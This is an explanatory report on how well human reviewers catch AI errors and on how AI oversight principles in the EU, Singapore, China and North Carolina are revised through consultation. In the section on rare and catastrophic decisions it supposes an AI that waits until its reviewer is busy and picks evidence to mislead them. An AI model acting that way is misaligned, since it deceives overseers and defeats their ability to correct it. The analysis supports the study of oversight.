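| Answering questions on skin disease, 2026 | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Lending 100 units, average repayment | 109.1 | 119.8 | 109.8 |

The AI's 87.5 percent accuracy on skin disease is calculated from counts published by Chanda and colleagues, which imply that it was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions. The physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of those 92, so *c* was about 34 percent. But they finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where the AI was right, so *f* was about 10 percent. The AI alone would have made 92 errors, while the physicians, who had the final say, made 128. At those rates, physicians would reduce errors only if the AI was wrong in more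 than about 24 percent of cases, and this one was wrong in 12.5 percent.

The physicians had made 215 errors without the AI, so using it also prevented 87 errors. Which comparison matters depends on how decisions are made now. If our bank's officers now assess loans unaided, giving them a good model will probably reduce errors, but if the model now decides alone, requiring an officer to approve each decision may well increase them. A law that requires human approval could therefore do good at one bank and harm at another that uses the same model.

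### When the AI is wrong

Average accuracy can hide how reviewers perform when the AI is wrong, which is when they are most needed. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

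Experience therefore reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation, also found that more senior trainees were much less prone to automation bias, though it included only about 20 trainees.

AI errors can still mislead doctors who have general training in AI. In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted serious errors into some of its advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that physicians who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower than those who received sound advice. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

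An AI's evidence can also make its errors more persuasive. In the skin disease study, there were 48 decisions in which the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. When physicians thought that none of the AI's sources supported its answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive-looking sources at random. But the danger is plausible, because a passage about the right disease looks like proof even if it does not settle which drug to prescribe.

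To judge whether its doctors resist bad advice, a hospital needs to know how often they give up a correct answer when the AI is wrong. Some results look more reassuring because they cover all decisions, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that, in a trial with pathologists, accuracy got worse after AI advice in only 0.6 percent of all observations. In the skin disease study, physicians gave up a correct answer in only 3 percent of all decisions, but in 35 percent of the 48 decisions where they were right and the AI was wrong.

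*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial that looked for automation bias in a working clinic. An algorithm could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's assessments, but weaker evidence that they would catch its errors, because doctors who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result.

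### Designing the review

If reviewers fail this often, governments could abandon human review or try to improve its design. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) proposes treating oversight as a layer of the safety system around an AI, with its own staff, tools and goals. The overseers monitor the AI, judge the risk and intervene when necessary. Under this proposal, oversight is effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a signature on each file would not be enough.

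The layer can have several levels. At our bank, an officer might correct single refusals as they happen, an engineer might look for patterns over several weeks and retrain the model, and a compliance officer might enforce the law. If the model starts refusing too many self-employed people, the engineer may notice long before any officer does, because each refusal looks reasonable by itself.

Gaube and colleagues list five preconditions, which the bank could apply as follows:

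- *Information availability.* The officer can see the applicant's payslips as well as the model's score.
- *Information detection.* The screen makes a contradiction between the two easy to notice.
- *Information interpretation.* The officer knows whether the contradiction suggests an error or merely an unusual job.
- *Oversight capability.* The officer has the skill, the authority and the willingness to overrule the model.
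- *Intervention feasibility.* Overruling the model works, and does not take so long that the applicant loses the house.

The framework was applied to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis by filling in a template for each. In the hiring case, this exposed a danger that two overseers would each leave the job to the other. The exercise did not measure whether overseers who meet all five conditions catch more errors.

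The framework also treats monitoring as a problem of *signal detection*, or distinguishing real warning signs from harmless oddities. This helps explain why telling reviewers to be more sceptical can increase errors. Suppose that, after such a warning, the reviewer corrects 60 percent of errors instead of 40 but overturns 12 percent of correct decisions instead of 5. The reviewer now fixes 30 errors and creates 114, so the total number of errors rises from about 78 to 134. To help the reviewer correct more errors without overturning more correct decisions, the bank has to provide better evidence, such as a document that was not given to the model.

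Researchers have tested some of the usual recommendations much more than others. The Pakistani trial tested general training, but none of the experiments above trained reviewers on errors that their own model was known to make. A bank could test this by showing half of its officers 50 past refusals that proved wrong, then testing all of them on new files that include both errors and correct decisions. The experiments also did not vary how much time reviewers had. The skin disease study gave an expected time of 20 to 30 minutes for all 16 questions but reported no time limit, and the GPT-4 trial gave both groups the same hour. Reviewers with 20 minutes probably catch more errors than reviewers with one minute, but these results cannot show how many more.

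All reviewers were also equally free to override the AI. The European professionals could reject any recommendation without explaining themselves to a manager, but this freedom did not help them. Freedom to override is therefore not sufficient, though it is necessary, since a reviewer who may not overrule the AI cannot correct anything. An experiment that made overriding harder for some reviewers, for instance by requiring a written justification, might reduce *f* but might also reduce *c*.

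Explanations have been studied more, with mixed results. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. In 2026 they found that people gained more from generative AI when it provided explanations, and that results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Both 2026 findings are correlations across experiments, so other differences between the experiments may account for them.

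Checking may be easier if the reviewer can answer a series of narrow questions. When a lender sues over a debt and the borrower does not respond, a court can rule for the lender by default, and a reviewer has to check that the lender's paperwork is in order. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant that cited the relevant documents raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by more than a quarter. Reviewers also made 62 percent fewer errors about the balance of the debt. Citations may have misled some of the physicians but seem to have helped here, perhaps because it is easier to check a sum of money against a page than to judge whether a textbook passage proves a diagnosis.

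Another option is to combine independent opinions instead of having one party review the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because they made different mistakes. This works only while the opinions remain independent. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may repeat its error, which is then counted twice.

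The bank could also have people review only the applications about which the model is least certain. Suppose that these are 100 applications, a tenth of the total, and that they contain half of the model's 50 errors. In that group *e* is 25 percent, well above the 11 percent at which our original reviewer becomes useful. The reviewer would fix 10 errors and spoil about four correct decisions, so the number of errors would fall from 50 to about 44, whereas having the same person review every application did harm. But selective review depends on the model being uncertain where it is likely to be wrong, and it would miss any error that the model makes with confidence.

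### A human decision as something people are owed

Someone could accept all these results and still want a human to decide. Even if software could predict an election's result almost perfectly, a government could not cancel the vote, because citizens authorise people to govern them by voting. A criminal trial may be similar. If only a judge or jury has the authority to send someone to prison, a program does not gain that authority by being more accurate.

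The argument from dignity concerns the person affected by the decision. A mother who may lose custody of her child has reason to want a hearing from someone who understands what that loss means and could change their mind because of what she says. On this view, having a program evaluate her statement instead denies her the treatment she deserves, and a more accurate decision cannot fully make up for that.

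This argument is strongest where the decision expresses a judgement about a person, as in punishment, or depends on disputed values, and weaker where the decision has a factually correct answer. Most patients would probably prefer a correct diagnosis from a machine to a wrong one from a sympathetic doctor, though they may want the doctor to explain it and discuss the treatment.

Accuracy still matters because the additional errors harm people. In our first example, giving all 1,000 applicants a human decision means that about 28 more of them get the wrong one, and they might reasonably object. One way to respect both interests is to let people choose a human decision. European and British data protection law partly does this by letting people ask for human intervention after an automated decision. The choice would be fairer if they knew which kind of decision was more likely to be right.

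Dignity also requires more than most review procedures provide. A reviewer who approves everything in eight seconds does not change the error rate and has not listened to anyone. Some human decisions are themselves undignified. The European professionals were significantly less likely to choose applicants from other countries, and an applicant whom a banker rejects for being Italian gains little from the banker being human. If dignity is the reason for human decisions, a proper hearing in a few kinds of case would be better than a cursory sign-off in all of them. Defending human decisions on grounds of dignity also avoids the false reassurance that Green criticised.

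### Rare and catastrophic decisions

The experiments provide little evidence about decisions such as whether to launch a weapon or shut down a power grid. Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them. The radiologists saw 12 wrong suggestions in 50, and the AI in the skin disease study erred once in eight decisions. If a system fails only once in 10,000 decisions, a study with 736 decisions has about a 7 percent chance of including a failure.

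Reviewers may do worse when errors are that rare. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. Airports deal with this by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine, which keeps staff alert and shows who is missing things. The operator of a dangerous AI system could also plant false recommendations, as long as nobody could act on one by mistake.

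Even a poor reviewer may be worth having when the potential harm is large enough. Suppose an AI recommends a disastrous action once in 10,000 times, and a reviewer stops 40 percent of the disasters but also blocks 5 percent of the sound actions. The reviewer blocks about 1,250 sound actions for every disaster prevented, but if a disaster is a million times as bad as a needless delay, they still prevent far more harm than they cause. This supports giving people a veto over irreversible actions, even where they are less accurate than the AI. It does not support letting them order such an action against the AI's advice, because a mistake would then cause the disaster. The argument for a veto also assumes that blocking is the safe choice, which may be false if the AI is recommending an emergency shutdown.

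The AI systems in these experiments were also not trying to get past the reviewer. Some made ordinary mistakes, and researchers planted the other errors. A system pursuing a particular result could wait until its reviewer was busy and present the evidence most likely to persuade them. In the skin disease study, physicians gave up correct answers more often when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one, although nobody had chosen those sources to mislead them. Reviewers may well do worse against an AI that selects its evidence to mislead them.

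Decisions about a whole AI system differ from checks on its individual outputs. A committee deciding whether to release a frontier model may have weeks, can order more tests and can argue with experts who disagree, but it has no known correct answer to check its decision against. A radiologist's error rate on 50 mammograms is therefore poor evidence that such a committee would decide well or badly.

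## How the principles are revised through consultation

Findings about how badly people review AI should change frameworks' guidance on human review, and may sometimes do so. In January 2026, Singapore's IMDA advised that organisations using AI agents should regularly audit whether human oversight still worked, but did not explain how. In May it added that they could track how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions, and how long reviewers take. The addition may have come from IMDA's own staff or from one of the more than 60 companies that sent feedback. Outsiders cannot tell which, because IMDA did not publish the comments with the new version.

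Showing that a consultation changed a principle requires the draft, the comments, the final text and the drafters' reasons for each edit. None of the bodies that produced these five texts supplied all four.

| | Who drafted it | Who could comment | Did they publish the comments? | Did they explain the changes? | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ethics guidelines, 2019 | 52 experts chosen by the European Commission | Anyone | Yes | In general terms | The experts; the Commission then endorsed the main requirements |
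| EU code of practice, 2025 | 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs | About 1,000 registered participants | Not as a set | In general terms, with each draft | The Commission and the member states' AI Board |
| Singapore's agent framework, version 1.5, 2026 | IMDA | Anyone, through an online form | No | With a list of the main changes | IMDA |
| China's framework 3.0, 2026 | TC260, with institutes and companies | Invited bodies, on the official account | No | In general terms, in the preface | TC260, under the internet regulator's guidance |
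| North Carolina's AI roadmap, 2026 | An advisory council and state staff | Stakeholders from government, business, education and labour | None reported | It was the first version | The council could only recommend |

### One sentence in Brussels

The European Commission appointed its 52 experts in June 2018. They published draft ethics guidelines on 18 December, and more than 500 people and organisations commented before the deadline of 1 February 2019. The Commission published the comments online.

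In the draft, the experts wrote that "the greater degree of autonomy that is given to an AI system", the more testing and the stricter governance it needs, other things being equal. In the final text of April 2019, they changed the condition to "the less oversight a human can exercise over an AI system" and left the rest of the sentence almost the same.

This change substantially affects how much testing some systems need. Our bank's loan model, which applies one scoring formula to 4,000 applications a day, would have needed little extra testing under the draft because it has very little autonomy. The final version requires more because nobody can watch the model closely. An agent that plans its own work while an employee approves each step would need less testing under the final version than under the draft. The new wording fits a principle of human authority better because it depends on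 what people can do about a system, but it also gives companies a reason to exaggerate how much their reviewers can oversee.

Nobody can show that a comment led to this edit. The experts thanked the contributors and wrote that they had considered the feedback, but they did not answer individual comments or explain particular changes. Even if one of the 500 contributors had proposed this wording, the experts might have reached it in their own meetings.

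The group made an earlier change before the public saw a draft. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that he had helped draw up a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. One was AI that people can no longer understand and control. According to Metzinger, industry members insisted on removing the phrase "red lines", and the December draft used "critical concerns" instead. People who commented in January could hardly defend a prohibition they had never seen. This is one participant's account of a closed discussion. Metzinger still considered the guidelines the best of their kind in the world.

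### Three drafts of the code of practice

The chairs of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version in July 2025. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, four weeks over Christmas for the second and less than three weeks for the third.

The definition of loss of control improved over successive drafts. The first draft's definition was circular, since it amounted to being unable to control powerful autonomous AI. By the third draft, the chairs had added the inability to oversee such models and listed warning signs such as deception. In the final version, they specified that people could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. Evaluators could do little with the first definition, but they can test whether a model shuts down.

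The chairs described the main changes at the start of each draft. The Commission did not publish the participants' comments as a set, although some organisations posted their own, so it is unclear who asked for the three powers.

Participants disagreed more strongly about which risks developers must always assess. The second draft included large-scale discrimination among these compulsory risks, but in the third the chairs moved it to a list of risks that developers might consider. Civil-society groups objected, but it was not made compulsory again. Loss of control remained compulsory throughout. Opinions of the consultation may therefore depend on whether a person is more concerned about catastrophic risk or about harms such as a biased model rejecting job applicants.

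In August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate. Developers then decided whether to sign. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers who don't sign must still comply with the AI Act in some other way. But their freedom to refuse gave them leverage over the drafters, because the code would achieve little if nobody signed it.

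### What Singapore's list of changes left out

Singapore's changes are easier to see. MDDI, the digital ministry, called the agent framework a "living document" at its launch and invited feedback from all interested parties. Four months later, IMDA published version 1.5 with a page listing the main changes by chapter, including the new checks on reviewers.

Those checks are stricter than anything in the first version. IMDA warns that a low rate of overrides may mean reviewers are rubber-stamping, and that very short response times may mean they are tired or trust the agent too much. It suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. Organisations can require a written justification before someone approves or rejects a high-risk action. If no supervisor is reachable, the system should refuse the action by default.

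The list leaves out a smaller edit to the strictest of the four levels of human involvement. In IMDA's January text, the human at this level "directs and approves every step taken by an agent". In May this became "reviews and approves every agent action". Under the new wording, the human no longer chooses what happens next and can only respond to what the agent proposes. If our bank's agent proposes freezing a customer's card, a reviewer can refuse, but may not think to phone the customer instead.

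This edit may have been meant only to match the definition to the level's name, which had been "agent proposes, human operates" from the start. But it removed a human power from the definition, and a reader who relied on the list of changes would have missed it. IMDA names the organisations that helped but doesn't connect any of them to an edit, so this change can't be traced to a comment either.

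IMDA's questions probably shaped the answers too. It asked whether its descriptions of agents were accurate, whether its four areas of advice were practical, and what risks or good practices it should add. It did not ask which decisions a person must always make. Respondents could have raised this anyway, but people tend to answer the questions they are asked.

### A new Chinese version every September

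TC260 released its three frameworks on 9 September 2024, 15 September 2025 and 14 September 2026, each during China's national cybersecurity week. The first, the *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), sought the cooperation of groups ranging from governments to individuals, which is different from involving them in the drafting.

China's national computer emergency response centre organised the work on version 2.0 with specialist AI institutions, research institutes and companies, according to the official notice translated by Geopolitechs. Sheehan and Singer found that the acknowledgements list Alibaba, Huawei, universities, leading laboratories and technical bodies close to the government. TC260 organised the drafting of version 3.0 itself. The official release notice names two participants, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre, and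 mentions other, unnamed research institutes and companies.

Li Yangchun and Wang Zhiwei, who explained the new framework in the state media, work for those two bodies, which helped write it. Neither was therefore an outside reviewer, though Wang did point out gaps in China's testing.

The official account of version 3.0 mentions invited contributors but no open comment period. Neither the notice nor TC260's preface mentions a public draft or a deadline for comments. An open consultation may still have taken place, but it would normally have needed an announcement.

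TC260 also runs much larger meetings. On 12 and 13 May 2026, its working group on AI safety standards met in Shanghai with over 350 representatives of more than 200 organisations and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Two eight-hour days would allow an hour per standard, or about ten seconds per representative, so most of the drafting must happen in smaller groups. The meeting was about standards, and nothing connects it to a particular sentence in version 3.0.

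Chinese rules normally require a public comment period for draft national standards. Outsiders may therefore be able to comment when TC260 turns the principle of human control into a technical standard, but by then the drafters will have already settled the principle itself. Commenters could still influence the important question of what counts as a "critical stage".

TC260's wording on human control changed each year. Readers can compare the published versions, but not the drafts between them. TC260 attributed the 2026 revision as a whole to new trends in AI, which doesn't show who chose the wording on human control. Outside scholars may have had little influence on it. Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that Chinese academics debated AI governance intensely but seemed to have limited influence on policy.

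### A council that can only advise

For *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council about the thinking behind the state's AI roadmap, five before its release in July 2026 and four afterwards. They also read 49 governance documents from 19 states.

The roadmap has 25 recommendations, each with an owner and a date. One recommendation, that AI systems should not make final decisions on benefits, is a version of human final authority. A member explained, "We're not going to take people out of the process." This statement is better evidence of the drafters' intention than the other cases offer, but it does not show that anyone outside the Council asked for the rule.

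The Council cannot make the rule binding. Another member said, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates." Members also said some commitments had to wait because agencies lacked the staff to carry them out, so staff shortages can affect a text as much as consultation comments do.

Suppose a woman in North Carolina loses her food benefits after an AI system flags her file and a caseworker signs the decision. She can appeal to the county, then the state, then a court. But Gaikwad and colleagues found no AI rule in force that would entitle her to learn that AI was involved, challenge its role or have its error corrected. A policy requires state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but it also states that it creates no enforceable right. If the agency forgets to tell her, she has no reason to ask about the AI.

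Gaikwad and colleagues call the resulting danger "legitimacy before protection". A government publishes a roadmap and a list of its AI systems, people begin to trust it, and legislators conclude that the problem is under control before anyone has gained any rights. They present this as a risk to test and do not claim that it has happened. An early test is the roadmap's public feedback channel, scheduled for December 2026. If the state names an office that must answer complaints and can correct errors, the roadmap is leading to protection. If the channel only measures public opinion, the danger looks more likely.

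In the interviews, some council members also identified groups that were missing. One said that "there were no community voices, no activists", and that young people "were not included". Another said that "the big gap is the average North Carolinian". The study has a similar gap because it draws on interviews with nine council members but none with residents who live with these systems.

### How often to rewrite a safeguard

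The case for frequent revision is that AI changes quickly. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng describes China's release of three versions in three years as taking small, quick steps. Wen argues that AI has moved since late 2025 from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so the newest version concentrates on agents. 央广网 reports that Li Yangchun likewise told state media that the framework should develop in step with the technology. An unrevised 2024 text would now give little guidance to a company whose agents make payments.

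Revision can also make a vague safeguard usable. Singapore's advice to audit human oversight was of little use until IMDA suggested what to measure. A new version need not put the old commitments at risk. According to SESEC, China's second framework kept the structure of the first and added detail to each part.

A body that can add safeguards through yearly revisions can also remove them. In 2024 the US government told federal agencies to notify people when AI affected certain decisions about them, and to offer them an opt-out, human review and an appeal. A memo replaced those rules in April 2025 without needing a vote in Congress. It kept human oversight and appeals but dropped the notice and the opt-out, as Gaikwad and colleagues point out. People can still appeal, but they are less likely to know that there is an AI decision to appeal against.

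Suppose each revision has a 5 percent chance of weakening a particular safeguard, and nobody ever restores it. After ten yearly revisions, the chance that the safeguard has been weakened is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. With two revisions a year, it is about 64 percent. These assumptions are pessimistic, since later drafters sometimes repair a safeguard. But the companies that a safeguard restrains will probably follow every revision, while the people it protects may not notice that a word has been removed.

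A safeguard written into law can still be changed, but more slowly. The EU wrote human oversight into a binding act, but lawmakers later postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. In Canada, a proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025, leaving people to rely on a government directive that the executive can amend. Gaikwad and colleagues conclude that protections from the executive can be introduced quickly but are easy to revoke, while those in statutes take longer to introduce but last longer.

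Governments could revise a document's technical advice every year but make it hard to change the part that says who holds the final decision. TC260 did nearly the reverse when it put its strictest sentence on final authority in an appendix to a document it rewrites every year.

Drafters could also publish each new version with the deleted words visible, and give a reason whenever an edit reduces someone's power to refuse, stop or reverse an AI system's decision. This would take a few days' work. IMDA, for example, would have had to explain, perhaps in only one line, why the human no longer "directs" the agent.

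Frequent revision also depends on drafters hearing about failures. Gaikwad and colleagues argue that the next version reflects the experience of people who are able to complain. If a benefits claimant never learns that AI affected her case, drafters cannot learn from her experience, even if they revise the principles every year. A supplier that finds the rules inconvenient, by contrast, knows whom to contact.

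### Industry at the table

Companies have an advantage in these consultations. One North Carolina council member heard more from vendors than from constituents. Kentucky's AI task force heard from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Salesforce, among others. In Singapore, the organisations that IMDA thanks under "industry" include Google, Microsoft, Tencent, several banks and consultancies, and a few professional and research bodies, but no recognisable trade union or consumer association. During work on the EU's code, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had far less access.

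Even equal access would favour large companies. Suppose a proper response to each draft of the code took 40 hours. Three drafts would take 120 hours, or three full weeks for a charity's only policy officer. A developer with a policy team of 20 could assign one person and keep the other 19 on other work. Short deadlines make this worse, because the charity cannot spread the work over a longer period.

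Companies know things the drafters need. An official who has never run an AI agent will struggle to guess how many approval requests an engineer can handle before clicking "yes" to all of them. In a case study for IMDA's new version, Tencent describes how its coding assistant can read files freely but must ask before changing them. Permission to edit lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project, unless a later command looks suspicious. Other companies could copy or criticise these details. However, this is Tencent's description of its own product, and IMDA would learn more if someone independent measured how often the engineers read what they approve.

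Singapore's advice on oversight became more demanding after more than 60 companies commented on it, so industry comments don't always weaken a text. Some of the companies may have wanted stricter advice, because careful companies lose business to careless ones when the rules are vague, and sellers of monitoring software gain customers from strict rules. One North Carolina council member described industry as "begging for guardrails", though another warned that the large model providers had "enormous influence" and interests of their own.

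The reply justifies consulting companies about facts more than it justifies letting them decide. If our bank tells a regulator that no employee can check 600 actions an hour, the regulator can test that. If the bank adds that the agent should therefore freeze cards without approval, it is judging how much risk its customers should bear. The bank has no special expertise in that, and its customers have at least as much right to be heard. They might accept slower service or want the agent to do less.

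In China, industry's role may grow as the framework turns into standards. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance said that industry bodies could bring users and security companies together to write standards, some of which might become national ones, 央广网 reports. Companies would then help define how the principle of human control, which was developed under state guidance, applies in practice.

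If governments published the comments, researchers could measure whether industry weakens human authority. They could mark every edit between a draft and the final version that adds to or reduces a person's power to refuse, stop or reverse an AI decision, then check who asked for it. If companies had requested 15 of 20 weakening edits but only 5 of 20 strengthening ones, the case that industry weakens human authority would look strong, though some of those edits might still have been sensible. Of the five texts here, only the EU's 2019 guidelines have the public draft and published comments needed for such a study, which would still miss anything the experts removed before releasing the draft in December 2018.
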